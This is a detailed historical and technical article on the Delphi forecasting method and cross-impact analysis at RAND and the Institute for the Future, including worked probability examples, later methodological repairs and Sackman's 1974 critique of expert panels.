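# Delphi and cross-impact analysis at the Institute for the Future, and the dispute over expert forecasting

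## How Delphi works, what the Institute changed, and who used it

In the Delphi method, a panel of experts answers questions anonymously over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and their colleagues developed it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, and planners have used it mainly to forecast when new technologies will arrive. The Institute for the Future (IFTF), which Helmer and others founded in 1968, refined the method and carried out Delphi studies for companies and governments. Its researchers also developed cross-impact analysis, which estimates how each event in a set would change the probability of the others if it occurred. In a 1974 report for RAND, Harold Sackman urged companies and governments to drop the usual form of Delphi as unreliable and unvalidated, and forecasters have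 argued since about the value of expert panels' answers.

Helmer and his colleagues wanted the judgement of a group without the drawbacks of a meeting. In a meeting, a fluent speaker can win people over with a bad argument, members hesitate to back down from what they have said publicly, and a majority sways the rest. Panellists in a Delphi study fill in questionnaires separately and do not meet. The organisers then send them the group's answers without saying who gave them. This feedback usually consists of the middle answer and the spread, sometimes with the reasons panellists gave for extreme answers.

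### One forecast through four rounds

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) was the first to apply Delphi to a major long-range forecast. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and asked for forecasts up to fifty years ahead. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Most were engineers, physical scientists or mathematicians, and the respondents included Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and the philosopher Carl Hempel. The group was hardly neutral, since RAND, which ran the study, employed 35 of the 82 and retained another 7 as consultants, together just over half. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 responses came back per panel in each round.

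In an open-ended first questionnaire, the organisers asked the science panel to name inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They then cut the replies down to 49 items, including chemical control over heredity through molecular biology.

In the second questionnaire, each panellist divided the probability of each event among a series of periods, running from 1965–68 to after 2013. The organisers used these figures to estimate the year by which the panellist gave the event an even chance of happening. For example, a hypothetical panellist who put 30% on the years before 1986 and 40% on 1986–1997 would reach 50% near the middle of the later period. The organisers then ranked all the panellists' even-chance years. The median is the year in the middle of that ranking, and the interquartile range is the span that holds the middle half of the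 answers. These measures work better than an average because some panellists answered "never", which can be ranked last but can't be averaged. For control over heredity, the median was 1993 and the interquartile range was 1982 to 2033.

The spread was wide, so the organisers included the item in the third questionnaire, narrowing it to control over hereditary *defects*. They told the panel that its members agreed the event would occur but disagreed about when. Anyone whose new estimate was especially early or late had to give a brief reason. The fourth questionnaire presented the majority view, that the event would occur by 2000, and the dissenters' argument that it would occur later or never. The dissenters reasoned that treatment would have to take place during embryonic development, when the foetus is out of reach, and so would have to wait until gestation outside the womb was possible.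 The organisers also reworded the item again to make clear that they were asking about feasibility, not public acceptance.

| Questionnaire | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Width in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1982 | 1993 | 2033 | 51 |
| Third | 1989 | 2000 | 2015 | 26 |
| Fourth | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 20 |

This narrowing of the spread from round to round is known as convergence. Across all the repeated questions on the science, automation, space and weapons panels, Gordon and Helmer found that the final interquartile range was typically five-eighths of the original one. The cause of the narrowing is much harder to identify, because panellists had seen one another's answers and reasons, but the wording of the questions and the membership of the panel had also changed. On the science panel, 47% of participants answered only one of the four questionnaires. Under these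 conditions, the median forecast for drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The organisers suspected that people had read the original question in different ways, and offered only as a conjecture that better wording had helped to narrow the ranges.

Gordon and Helmer had no statistical rule for when to stop. After the second questionnaire they judged that 10 of the 49 science items had reached a reasonable consensus, announced this and invited objections. One such consensus was that reliable weather forecasts would come "not within 5 but within 35 years". They pursued 17 of the remaining 39 items and dropped the rest. The five-eighths figure therefore describes only items they had chosen to repeat, and they conceded that they could not guess whether the dropped ones would have converged. Later practice was no stricter. Computer Sciences Corporation's *Study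 Plan to Identify Long Term National Telecommunications Needs and Priorities* (1974), a handbook for the US space agency NASA, gives two or more rounds as the norm, with four often preferred.

Even after feedback, the uncertainty stayed large, and a planner who used only the median dates would miss it. For events that the panels expected within the next few decades, the interquartile range was on average about as long as the time until the median date. An event with a median date of 2000, then 36 years off, would have quartiles near 1988 and 2024. For panellists who also named a year by which they felt 90% sure the event would happen, that year was a median of 1.8 times as far away as their even-chance year.

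Gordon and Helmer acknowledged faults in their procedure. They had lost too many panellists between rounds, let too much time pass, and asked people about subjects outside their competence. Many questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and some required a single date for a change that would come gradually. They also thought they should have pressed dissenters harder for reasons and given the rest of the panel a chance to criticise those reasons, even if that meant another round. Without that step, a lone dissenter's correct answer goes unnoticed among the others in the upper or lower quarter.

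One panellist pointed out that a published forecast can change the event. For example, if forecasters announce that the United States is losing the race to the Moon, the country may redouble its efforts. The reply was that a forecast can still be consistent with its own effect. Let f(x) be the probability of an event once someone has announced that its probability is x. If f is continuous, then f(x) = x for at least one value of x, and a forecaster who announces that value has given a probability that remains correct after the announcement. This argument doesn't show panellists how to find the value, however, and Gordon and Helmer accepted that some people might skew their answers to bring about the outcomes they wanted.

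### What the Institute changed

Helmer and Gordon knew of these faults when they left to start a new organisation. Wikipedia's *Institute for the Future* names Helmer, Gordon, Paul Baran, Arnold Kramish and Frank Davidson as the five founders. They opened the Institute in Middletown, Connecticut, in 1968, as a non-profit spin-off from RAND. According to the Institute's *What We Do*, a Ford Foundation grant paid for the start, and the purpose was to bring new research methods into business and public life. The Institute still quotes its articles of incorporation, which refer to identifying social and economic questions before they become "tomorrow's critical problems". Gordon served as vice-president until 1971, when, according to a National Academies biography, he founded a consulting firm, The Futures Group.

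The Institute's earliest change was to include an event's consequences in the forecast. A date alone does not tell a planner what will follow. In the 1964 study, the organisers had supplied much of that information themselves. For example, they drew up a table of what civilian advances might mean for weapons and labelled the entries as their own extrapolation. Gordon and Robert Ament's 1969 forecasts for the Institute, listed in its catalogue as *Forecasts of Some Technological and Scientific Developments and Their Societal Consequences*, put consequences next to the dates.

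A second large study also let the Institute examine Delphi's reliability, meaning how far the method gives the same answers when it is repeated or used with another panel. Ament wrote a comparison of the 1964 and 1969 Delphi studies, and Robert Sahr compiled *A Collation of Similar Delphi Forecasts*. Gordon worked on both the 1964 and 1969 studies, and the later panel had five more years of news to draw on, so agreement or disagreement between the two panels could have more than one explanation. Agreement between panels also does not establish validity, which for a forecast means how well the answers match what later happens.

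The 1964 study exposed ambiguous wording more plainly than any other fault in Delphi. The automation panel was asked when a machine of high intelligence would arrive, and the upper quartile of the first estimates was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median was 1995, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2025. When they added that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions, the range shrank to 1984 to 2000. Some of the panel's apparent disagreement about technology was probably due to the wording, though feedback was also influencing the panel. At the Institute, J. Salancik, W. Wenger and E. Helfer addressed this problem in *The Construction of Delphi Statements*, which the Institute lists as a reprint from the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

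Delphi was also slow. At two months a round, a four-round study takes most of a year, and in that time people drop out or change their minds because circumstances have changed. In *Delphi Process*, RAND's Bernice Brown (1968), who had handled much of the 1964 data, predicted that within a few years each expert might sit at a console linked to a computer, which would calculate the group's response and send it back immediately. The Institute worked on this in the early 1970s. Its catalogue lists a 1973 progress report by Andrew Lipinski, Hubert Lipinski and R. Randolph on "computer-assisted expert interrogation".

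In *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) call the computerised version real-time Delphi and point out that its organisers must settle the form of the exchange before anyone starts. With paper questionnaires, they can read the replies and redesign the next round around them, as happened with the heredity item. Computer Sciences Corporation mentions a further risk that answers to one round will run into the next and spoil the sequence on which the method depends.

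FORUM, the Institute's conferencing system, did more than automate a questionnaire. Roy Amara and Jacques Vallee presented it at an international computing congress in August 1974 as a "system to support interaction among people". The National Science Foundation and ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored the work. Later entries in the Institute's catalogue describe trials of computer conferencing with geologists and in managing NASA projects. By then the research was about how people work together at a distance, and forecasting was one of several uses for conferencing.

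### Companies and governments take it up

The Institute found customers because long-range planning had come into fashion. In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) described planning agencies looking further ahead and seeking something better than "haphazard intuitive gambles". Linstone and Turoff estimated that the number of Delphi studies was in the hundreds in 1969 and might have reached 1,000 by 1974.

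Some companies paid the Institute for studies. The chemical company DuPont sponsored the Institute's first numbered report, on how employee benefits might change. Gordon's *A Study of Potential Changes in Employee Benefits, Volume I* (1969) contains the summary and conclusions, and the third of the four volumes contains the Delphi study. For the telephone company AT&T, Baran and Andrew Lipinski wrote on the future of the telephone industry from 1970 to 1985. Baran also wrote on newsprint up to 2000 for MacMillan Bloedel, a forestry company in Vancouver. The company sold paper, and it had reason to worry because engineers were talking of delivering news by wire. These corporate studies were in the public domain. The Institute also worked for public bodies, including the state of Connecticut.

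Firms that ran their own Delphi studies mostly kept the results to themselves. The best-known was TRW, an American aerospace and electronics company. Its staff began a study called Probe in 1965 and by June 1966 had a fifty-page document with 401 forecasts. They followed it with Probe II. IBM's *Study of Advanced Applications* (1971) reversed the usual order by asking first what users of data processing would want to do and when, and then what machines they would need.

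The fullest account of a company's experience with Delphi comes from Bell Canada, the telephone company of Ontario and Quebec. Lawrence Day, who worked there, describes its six studies in Linstone and Turoff's collection. The planners wanted to know which new services for sending pictures and data people would adopt in schools, medicine, business and the home. They asked when, say, 20% or 55% of schools would be using a device, rather than when it would exist. This answers the complaint that a gradual change has no single date.

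The study of the home raised the question of who counts as an expert. Some at Bell Canada favoured researchers and planners working on "wired city" services, while others favoured the housewives who would be the customers. The company set up a panel of each, sent both the same first questionnaire, and in the second round showed each panel the other's figures and comments. Both panels expected people to buy packaged groceries electronically from home. They disagreed about fresh produce and about small and large appliances, which the housewives were more willing to buy without seeing first. One participant found it amusing that the experts had less trust in the shops: "Go with the housewives - we do most of the shopping." Seeing the other panel's views changed little, and the largest shift was that fewer of the experts now expected people to buy large appliances this way.

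The planners indexed every forecast and stored it in a computerised retrieval system, alongside trend studies and forecasts from elsewhere. They used this material in proposals for new services, reports on the business outlook and submissions to government commissions. Day says the Delphi material was an input to decisions and could rarely settle one alone. He also reports that readers repeatedly mistook the panels' views for the company's official position, although the reports expressly denied this. Day advocated the method, but his claim for it here is modest, and he gives no case in which a forecast from the six studies changed an investment.

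Governments used Delphi to set priorities as much as to forecast dates. In 1974, Canada's Department of Industry, Trade and Commerce issued Doyle's *How to Design, Structure and Perform a Delphi Study* as a working paper. By then the US Defense Department had used the method enough for Eisbernd, an Air Force major, to write a study of it, *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department* (1974).

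Chester Jones, writing in Linstone and Turoff's collection, reports an Air Force exercise that is more instructive than most because its organisers kept their panels apart. They had thirty proposals for future systems and too little laboratory money for all of them. Sixty-one senior staff ranked the proposals over three rounds in four panels, one of system planners and three from the avionics, propulsion and flight dynamics laboratories. Jones expected each laboratory to favour the proposals that depended on its own work, but he found no real sign of this, and one laboratory ranked its own proposals lower than any other panel did. The planners, however, saw little connection between the systems that current laboratory programmes would help most and those that mattered most for defence, which implied that the laboratories should be working on other things. The correlation between the planners'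 two rankings was about 0.3, compared with 0.45 to 0.79 for the laboratory panels.

The most awkward result was that, of all the panels, the planners converged least on how important each system would be to national defence, the question Jones thought they were best qualified to answer. If the Air Force had put all its experts in one panel, as most organisers of Delphi studies did, the laboratory experts' readier agreement would have narrowed the overall spread of answers, and the result might have passed for an expert consensus.

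## Cross-impact analysis: the calculation, its inconsistencies and its users

A Delphi panel forecasts its items one at a time, although the items often depend on one another. In the 1964 study, for example, the dissenters on hereditary defects linked the date of treatment to the date of gestation outside the womb. Medians and quartiles don't show such links. A planner who learns that two events each have an even chance can't tell how likely both are to happen, because that probability could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Cross-impact analysis also collects the experts' judgments of these links and calculates their combined effect. Schindler's *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (1979) describes it as an extension of Delphi intended to fill this gap.

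### From a game to a computer program

Gordon and Helmer first used the idea in a game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described a possible event and gave its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die, with probabilities written on its faces, to decide whether the event occurred. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it affected other events. For example, event 12 might become 10 percent more likely and event 53 15 percent less likely. At the end, the cards were in two stacks, one for events that had happened and one for those that had not. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, and sometimes did better by investing in a different event that would make it more likely.

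Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, dates the game to the mid-1960s and the method to 1966, while Andersson (2018), in *Future of the World*, dates the game to 1969 and names Hans Goldschmidt as a third inventor. Gordon seems to have reversed the rule for the die. In his version, an event occurs if the number rolled equals or exceeds its probability, so more probable events would occur less often.

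In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed the method on a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles. When one event occurred, the program changed the probability P of each other event to a new value P′:

P′ = aP² + (1 − a)P, where a = kS(t − t₁)/t

Here S is the strength of the impact, from 0 to 1, and k is +1 or −1 depending on its direction. The forecast covers t years and the first event occurs after t₁ years, so an event at the end of the period has no effect. Schindler gives a positive *a* for an event that makes another more likely, but the signs must be the other way round, because the formula equals P − aP(1 − P) and a positive *a* therefore lowers the probability. With *a* at −1, the strongest possible boost, an event's probability rises from 20% to 36%.

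Selwyn Enzer, a researcher at the Institute, objected that this ceiling ruled out cases in which an unlikely event becomes almost certain once another has happened. The formula also left the other probabilities unchanged when an event failed to occur. Gordon and Hayward had chosen the formula for convenience and did not insist on it. They had tried the program on the past decision to deploy the Minuteman missile and on the future of transport, using their own estimates.

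### One play of the matrix

Gordon teaches Enzer's later version, which uses odds, p/(1 − p). His example has four unnamed events. Each row of the matrix gives one event's initial probability and then its new probability if one of the others occurs.

| Probability of | Initially | If event 1 occurs | If event 2 occurs | If event 3 occurs | If event 4 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
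| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – |

The program turns each entry into an odds ratio. Event 2 raises the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.60, which takes its odds from 0.33 to 1.5, a ratio of 4.5. Event 2 also lowers the odds of event 3 from 3 to 1.5, a ratio of 0.5. Enzer assumed that each ratio stays the same however much other events have already changed the probability.

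To start a play, the program picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose it picks event 2 and draws 0.31. This is below event 2's probability of 0.40, so the event occurs. The probability of event 1 then rises from 0.25 to 0.60, that of event 3 falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and that of event 4 rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

Suppose event 4 comes next and also occurs. Its odds ratio for event 3 is about 0.41. The program multiplies event 3's current odds, 1.5, by 0.41 and gets 0.61, a probability of about 0.38. Gordon's list of steps has "initial odds" here, but using those would leave out the effect of event 2 and give event 3 a probability of 0.55.

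Suppose event 3, which now has a probability of 0.38, does not occur. The program calculates how this affects event 1 from the figures it already has. Event 1's initial probability must be a weighted average over the futures with and without event 3, so 0.25 = 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × P(1 | not 3), which gives P(1 | not 3) = 0.55. The odds ratio, relative to event 1's initial odds, is 3.67. Event 4 had left event 1's probability at 0.60, so multiplying by this ratio raises its odds from 1.5 to 5.5 and its probability to 0.85. The program then draws a random number to decide whether event 1 occurs, which ends the play.

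After thousands of plays, an event's new probability is the share of plays in which it occurred. Early users ran at least a thousand. According to Schindler, a later researcher named Johnson found that the averages settled within about fifty. Fifty seems too few for fine comparisons, since it leaves a standard error of 7 percentage points on a probability near one half, compared with 1.6 for a thousand plays.

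Filling in the matrix is the laborious part, and Gordon remarks that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." A study with n events needs n² − n entries, so ten events require 90 judgements and forty require 1,560.

### Where the judgements conflict

Before they fill in the matrix, the experts have to know what an initial probability means. They can judge each event as though none of the others will happen, and the plays then correct those estimates. Or they can take the other events into account from the start, which Gordon calls the more elegant approach. In that case the plays should produce roughly the same probabilities the experts gave, and the matrix entries have to be consistent with them.

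This agreement puts limits on each entry. Gordon takes an event n with a probability of 0.50 and an event m with a probability of 0.60. Out of 100 possible futures, n occurs in 50 and m in 60, so they must overlap in at least 10 and can overlap in at most 50. Among the 60 futures with m, the share that also have n therefore lies between 10/60 and 50/60, or 0.17 and 0.83. The general rule follows from the averaging equation used above:

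P(1) = P(2) × P(1|2) + P(not 2) × P(1|not 2)

The last term, P(1|not 2), has to lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible value of P(1|2), and setting it to 1 gives the lowest:

[P(1) + P(2) − 1]/P(2) ≤ P(1|2) ≤ P(1)/P(2)

An expert whose answer falls outside the limits must change either that answer or an initial probability. Gordon thought that what people learned from making these changes was one of the method's main benefits.

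All twelve entries in his four-event matrix pass this test, but they fail a stricter one that he doesn't apply. The probability that events 1 and 2 both occur should be the same whichever event the calculation starts from, so P(1|2) × P(2) should equal P(2|1) × P(1). In the matrix, the first product is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and the second is 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125. The other five pairs of events also break this rule.

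| Pair of events | Probability of both, starting from the higher-numbered event | Probability of both, starting from the lower-numbered event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.240 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.113 | 0.213 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.375 | 0.240 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.350 | 0.220 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.275 | 0.450 |

In three of the pairs, even the direction of the effect differs. For example, event 1 makes event 3 more likely, while event 3 makes event 1 less likely, which is impossible with ordinary conditional probabilities.

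An analyst who compared only the initial and final probabilities would not notice the conflict. In plays with only events 1 and 2, event 1 would occur 25% of the time and event 2 40% of the time, as the experts had said, whichever event the program picked first. But both events would occur in 24% of plays when the program picked event 2 first and in 12.5% when it picked event 1 first.

### The causal reply and its price

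Defenders of the method reply that the entries were never meant to be ordinary conditional probabilities. Helmer (1977), in *A Cross-Impact Gaming Approach to Global Modeling*, says that an entry records the causal effect of one event on another, not a correlation. War may lead to rationing without rationing leading to war, although news of rationing would make a war more believable. On this reading, P(1|2) is the chance of event 1 if event 2 happens *first*, so the two products describe different sequences of events and need not be equal. Users still disagree on this point. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which proposes the method to companies developing artificial general intelligence, describes it as establishing correlations.

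The causal reading removes the contradiction, but an analyst who adopts it can no longer use the rule for ordinary conditional probabilities. Gordon's limits come from that rule, and so does the calculation of what happens when an event fails to occur. The experts therefore have to estimate the effect of non-occurrence separately.

The order of events also becomes part of the forecast, whereas Gordon's program picks it at random. His chemical industry illustration shows how much this can matter. The experts in it give declining returns on conventional research a probability of 0.20, falling to 0.05 if computers take over much of chemical research. When Gordon made the computer event certain and reran the matrix, the probability fell only to 0.13, about half the drop the experts had estimated. This is what one would expect if, in half of the plays, the program had decided declining returns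 before the computer event could affect it. In his second test, which made government intervention certain, the effects on the other events were halved in the same way.

Helmer's 1977 design partly solves this problem. He divided the future into "scenes", for instance ten of five years each, and an event in one scene could affect others only from the next scene on. He also asked for each event's probability as a function of time, so the order of events came from the experts' dates. But he warned that the forecasts were "no better than the inputs".

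### Repairs to the method

Norman Dalkey, one of Delphi's developers, took the opposing view in 1972 and used ordinary conditional probabilities in the matrix, so he could check the estimates against the standard rules of probability. He also pointed out that judgements about pairs of events are not enough to rank whole scenarios, because three or more events may interact. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the requirements for an admissible set of probabilities and offered bounds on joint outcomes that could replace the random plays. According to Schindler, they noticed that half the matrix determines the other half under the ordinary rules. Asking experts for both halves therefore invites contradictions.

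Also in 1972, Murray Turoff assumed that respondents' answers were consistent in their own terms, and he dropped the product rule. His program turned the answers into coefficients that could take any positive or negative value, showed respondents what followed from them, and let respondents revise their answers until they were satisfied. It then built one scenario, starting with the event whose probability was closest to 0 or 1. Schindler saw little reason to think events would be settled in that order.

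In 1978, Mitchell and Tydeman built the order of events into the questions themselves. They had found that the standard question often confused respondents, who tended to read it as asking what would follow if the other event came first. They therefore asked that question directly and calculated ordinary conditional probabilities from the replies. Their method required up to five judgements for each pair of events instead of two, so ten events could require 225 judgements instead of 90.

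Julius Kane's KSIM (1972) avoided inconsistent probabilities by using none. It models trends, such as car use, as fractions of their maximum. At each step the program raises a trend's level to a power, which is below 1 when the positive impacts on the trend outweigh the negative ones. A power of one half lifts a level of 0.50 to 0.71 but a level of 0.90 only to 0.95, so growth slows near the maximum. As Kane designed it, KSIM can't represent a sudden event. Hubert Lipinski and John Tydeman worked on adding events in an extended version that the Institute for the Future issued in 1978.

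In SMIC-74, the French researchers Duperrin and Godet accepted that experts would contradict themselves. Their program looks for non-negative scenario probabilities that add up to 1 and come as close as possible to the experts' answers. For events 1 and 2 in Gordon's matrix, taken alone, the probability that both happen would come out at about 0.18, halfway between 0.24 and 0.125. This makes the probabilities coherent, but 0.18 is not a figure any expert gave. Mitchell and Tydeman objected that many different sets of scenario probabilities can fit equally well. Six events make 64 scenarios, but judgements about single events and pairs supply only 21 separate probabilities for the fit.

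Recent probabilistic work deals with this objection by reporting a range. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2022) treats each expert statement as a constraint on the probabilities of all the scenarios together, and calculates the lowest and highest risk that the constraints allow. Its example is a nuclear waste repository. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2024) goes on to build a Bayesian network, a model of which uncertainties depend on which others, and applies it to 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces.

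The choice of formula still affects the results. *Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis*, Haapasalo's 2024 student project at Aalto University in Finland, compared the odds-ratio interpretation of a cross-impact with the one his colleagues were using. The two gave similar probabilities for the most likely scenarios but markedly different ones for the rest. He found that neither had a practical advantage over the other.

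A separate line of work, cross-impact balance analysis, does not use probabilities. Analysts score how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) defines a scenario as consistent if, for every factor, the combined influence of the others favours no alternative state more strongly than the one chosen. If the scores for high economic growth add up to +3 and those for low growth to −1, a scenario with low growth is inconsistent. Changing it to high growth may make another factor's state inconsistent, so the program repeats the correction until the scenario is consistent or enters a repeating cycle.

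Researchers are still developing this version. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) uses the same matrix to derive how a shock to one factor spreads, including cases where a factor first moves in the wrong direction and then reverses. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines the method with simulated panels to build scenarios up to 2050. But the method does not assign probabilities to consistent scenarios. Salo and colleagues consider this a serious defect in risk assessment, where an estimate should never be lower than the true risk.

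The arithmetic problems are now largely solved, since an analyst can turn contradictory judgements into coherent probabilities or valid bounds. The judgements themselves may still be inaccurate. The method assumes, at least in some uses, that people estimate conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones, and Gordon conceded in 1994 that "this is unproved".

### Who used it

Governments sponsored much of the Institute's work with the method. In September 1969, Helmer, Gordon, Enzer and two colleagues wrote a summary of long-range forecasting methods for Connecticut. The Institute includes it in its *Forecasting Methodologies* list. The same month, Enzer, Gordon and two others produced *A Simulation Game for the Study of State Policies*, which the Institute indexes under "cross impact matrix".

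A related game, Little and Feller's *STAPOL* (1970), followed a year later and simulated how policy, values, technology and social change affect the quality of life. The Institute for the Future indexes the game's manual under legislative actions, external events and "realistic probabilities", which suggests that players passed laws while chance events occurred. Helmer's 1977 paper explains how a cross-impact game can work along these lines. Each player has a budget and a list of priced actions, and a second matrix gives the effect of each action on the events and trends.

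Enzer took futures research to other public bodies. *Futures research as an aid to government planning in Canada* (Enzer, Boucher and Lazar, 1971) reported on four demonstration workshops. The US National Science Foundation funded *Research on Cross-Impact Techniques with Applications to Selected Problems* (Gordon, Rochberg and Enzer, 1970), which applied the technique to economics, political science and technology assessment. The foundation also sponsored Enzer's 1974 study of no-fault car insurance, under which drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the accident. *Assessing a Problem-Oriented Social Technology* (Enzer, 1974), an article in the journal *Futures*, drew on that study. The Institute's catalogue gives the subject and sponsor of the workshops and the insurance study, but does not record what part the matrix played in them or whether any government changed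 a decision as a result.

Intelligence analysts also used cross-impact analysis. Frank Moritz applied it to the future of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, in a study for the Central Intelligence Agency that appeared in a 1978 collection on the agency's quantitative work. Schindler, a US Navy lieutenant, wanted a method officials could use in a crisis, when information is plentiful but contradictory and time is short. He compared four versions and chose Mitchell and Tydeman's for a trial on an imaginary crisis in South Asia, because its questions made the order of events explicit. Some intelligence analysts have since replaced the numbers with plus and minus signs. Their matrix is quicker to fill in and can include things that aren't events, such as public opinion, but it doesn't produce probabilities.

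Sources disagree about how widely cross-impact analysis is used. Salo and colleagues describe it as widely used to inform management and policy decisions, but Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, found that very few scenario analysts had used either cross-impact analysis or probabilities. The first generation of scenario planners at the oil company Shell firmly opposed attaching probabilities to scenarios.

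## Sackman's 1974 critique of Delphi and the replies

Cross-impact analysis often takes its initial probabilities from a Delphi panel, so any fault in the panel's forecasts carries over into the analysis. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) looked for such faults in about 150 of several hundred Delphi studies. The US Air Force sponsored the work, and Barry Boehm had instigated it, convinced that RAND should have evaluated its own method long before.

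Sackman criticized what he called conventional Delphi, the form RAND had developed. He judged it against the American Psychological Association's 1966 standards for educational and psychological tests. The standards require a test's publisher to report who took part, how stable the results are and how well they match some outside criterion. He argued that Delphi studies neglected virtually every major area of the standards.

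Sackman recommended that institutions drop conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles, methods and main applications. He allowed that it might still be useful as an informal way to generate ideas. He was more cautious about the forecasts that companies and governments already had. Because he had not surveyed all the applications, he wrote that it was "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable and invalid.

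The psychologists' standards only partly fit Delphi. A test's norms must come from a representative sample, but a panel of engineers need not represent all engineers if the dates it forecasts turn out to be right. One standard does apply directly. If a test is recommended for long-term prediction but has been compared only with present-day criteria, its documentation must stress that the validity of its predictions is undetermined. Most long-range Delphi forecasts of the time needed that warning.

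Sackman's alternative was no better tested than Delphi. He told users to hire social scientists trained in psychological measurement, whose questionnaires he called "demonstrably superior". He cited no experiment in which those questionnaires had produced better forecasts, and acknowledged he had not systematically compared Delphi with other forecasting techniques.

### Whether experts do better than others

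Sackman thought the evidence suggested that experts forecast no better than anyone else, which would leave little reason to assemble a panel of them. He relied partly on Bell Canada's study of the home, in which Michael Bedford compared 25 housewives with 26 experts and reported "remarkably few differences" between them. But the forecasts could not be checked for years, so Bedford could show only that the panels agreed, and they could have been equally wrong. The housewives also knew a good deal about shopping from home, one of the main subjects.

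Sackman also ran an informal test. Over several years, he asked classes of about a dozen graduate students to rank the events in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study in the order they expected them to occur. The median correlation between a student's ranking and the experts' was about 0.70, where 1 would mean an identical order. He did not claim that the test was rigorous, and the students had about six more years of news to draw on. Rankings also leave out dates, so a student who expected every event thirty years later than the experts did would still have scored 1.

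Campbell's 1966 doctoral thesis provides better evidence, because he could check the forecasts. His groups predicted 16 short-term economic indicators. One of the two seminar groups was older and had more experience of professional forecasting. Sackman compared the groups' median forecasts and found that the experienced group was closer to the actual values 20 times and the other group 10 times, with two ties. If the two groups were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and Sackman treated the difference as marginal at best.

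A result that misses the threshold does not show that two groups are equal. Suppose the experienced group would win two comparisons out of three, the ratio in Campbell's data. With 16 independent indicators, it would need 13 wins to reach the 5% level, and it would get them only about one time in six. Bedford's panels were also small, with 25 people in one group and 26 in the other. At that size, a standard test has a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. To establish equality, an experimenter has to specify how small a difference would be unimportant and rule out anything larger, and Sackman cited no study that did so.

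He also dismissed some differences too readily. Victor Zarnowitz had studied eight sets of expert forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963. The experts' average error was $10 billion, compared with $12 billion for a simple extrapolation of the previous year's increase. Sackman called the two "effectively the same", although the experts' error was a sixth smaller.

Some of his evidence concerned confidence rather than expertise. Campbell found that forecasters who rated themselves highly were no more accurate, and in 1969 Norman Dalkey found the same for general-knowledge questions. These results are a reason not to let panellists grade themselves, but the evidence is mixed. Dalkey and Shure report a small but statistically significant correlation between self-rated competence and accuracy in *Group Judgment Technology*.

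The charge is most persuasive for questions about values and social change, where it is hard to say what expertise would consist of. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes two studies by Welty, who repeated a Delphi exercise on how technology would change American values. The original panel had 58 senior scientists and science administrators. Welty used 192 engineering students and then 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences. For technical questions, Sackman showed that Delphi's users had assumed the experts' advantage without testing it, but he did not show that the advantage does not exist.

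### Agreement and conformity

Sackman thought that panellists converged mainly because they conformed. He compared Delphi with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light moved. The light was fixed, but a fixed light seems to drift when the viewer can see nothing else. People who first judged it alone gave different answers, but they settled on a common figure over three further sessions in groups of two or three, where they heard one another's estimates.

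He also used a 1938 study in which Douglas McGregor asked people to forecast the membership of the US Communist Party for the coming year. Some had no figures for earlier years, some had the correct figures, and some had figures five times too high.

| Earlier figures supplied | People | Middle half of the forecasts | Share between 30,000 and 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 5% |
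| Correct | 376 | 33,000 to 38,000 | 83% |
| Five times too high | 246 | 160,000 to 180,000 | 0.8% |

The false figures produced close agreement on a badly wrong answer, while the correct figures produced agreement on a much better one, so whether feedback helps depends on its quality. In Delphi the feedback is the panel's own earlier median, which a dishonest organiser could change. OBrien cites three studies in which researchers sent panellists invented first-round results and the average answer moved towards the invented figure.

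*The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments on the effect of genuine feedback. Fourteen groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered about 350 almanac-style questions whose answers Dalkey knew but they did not. Sackman drew attention to Dalkey's finding that feeding back the median alone produced as much agreement as feeding back the median with panellists' reasons. This suggests that people moved towards the group without needing an argument.

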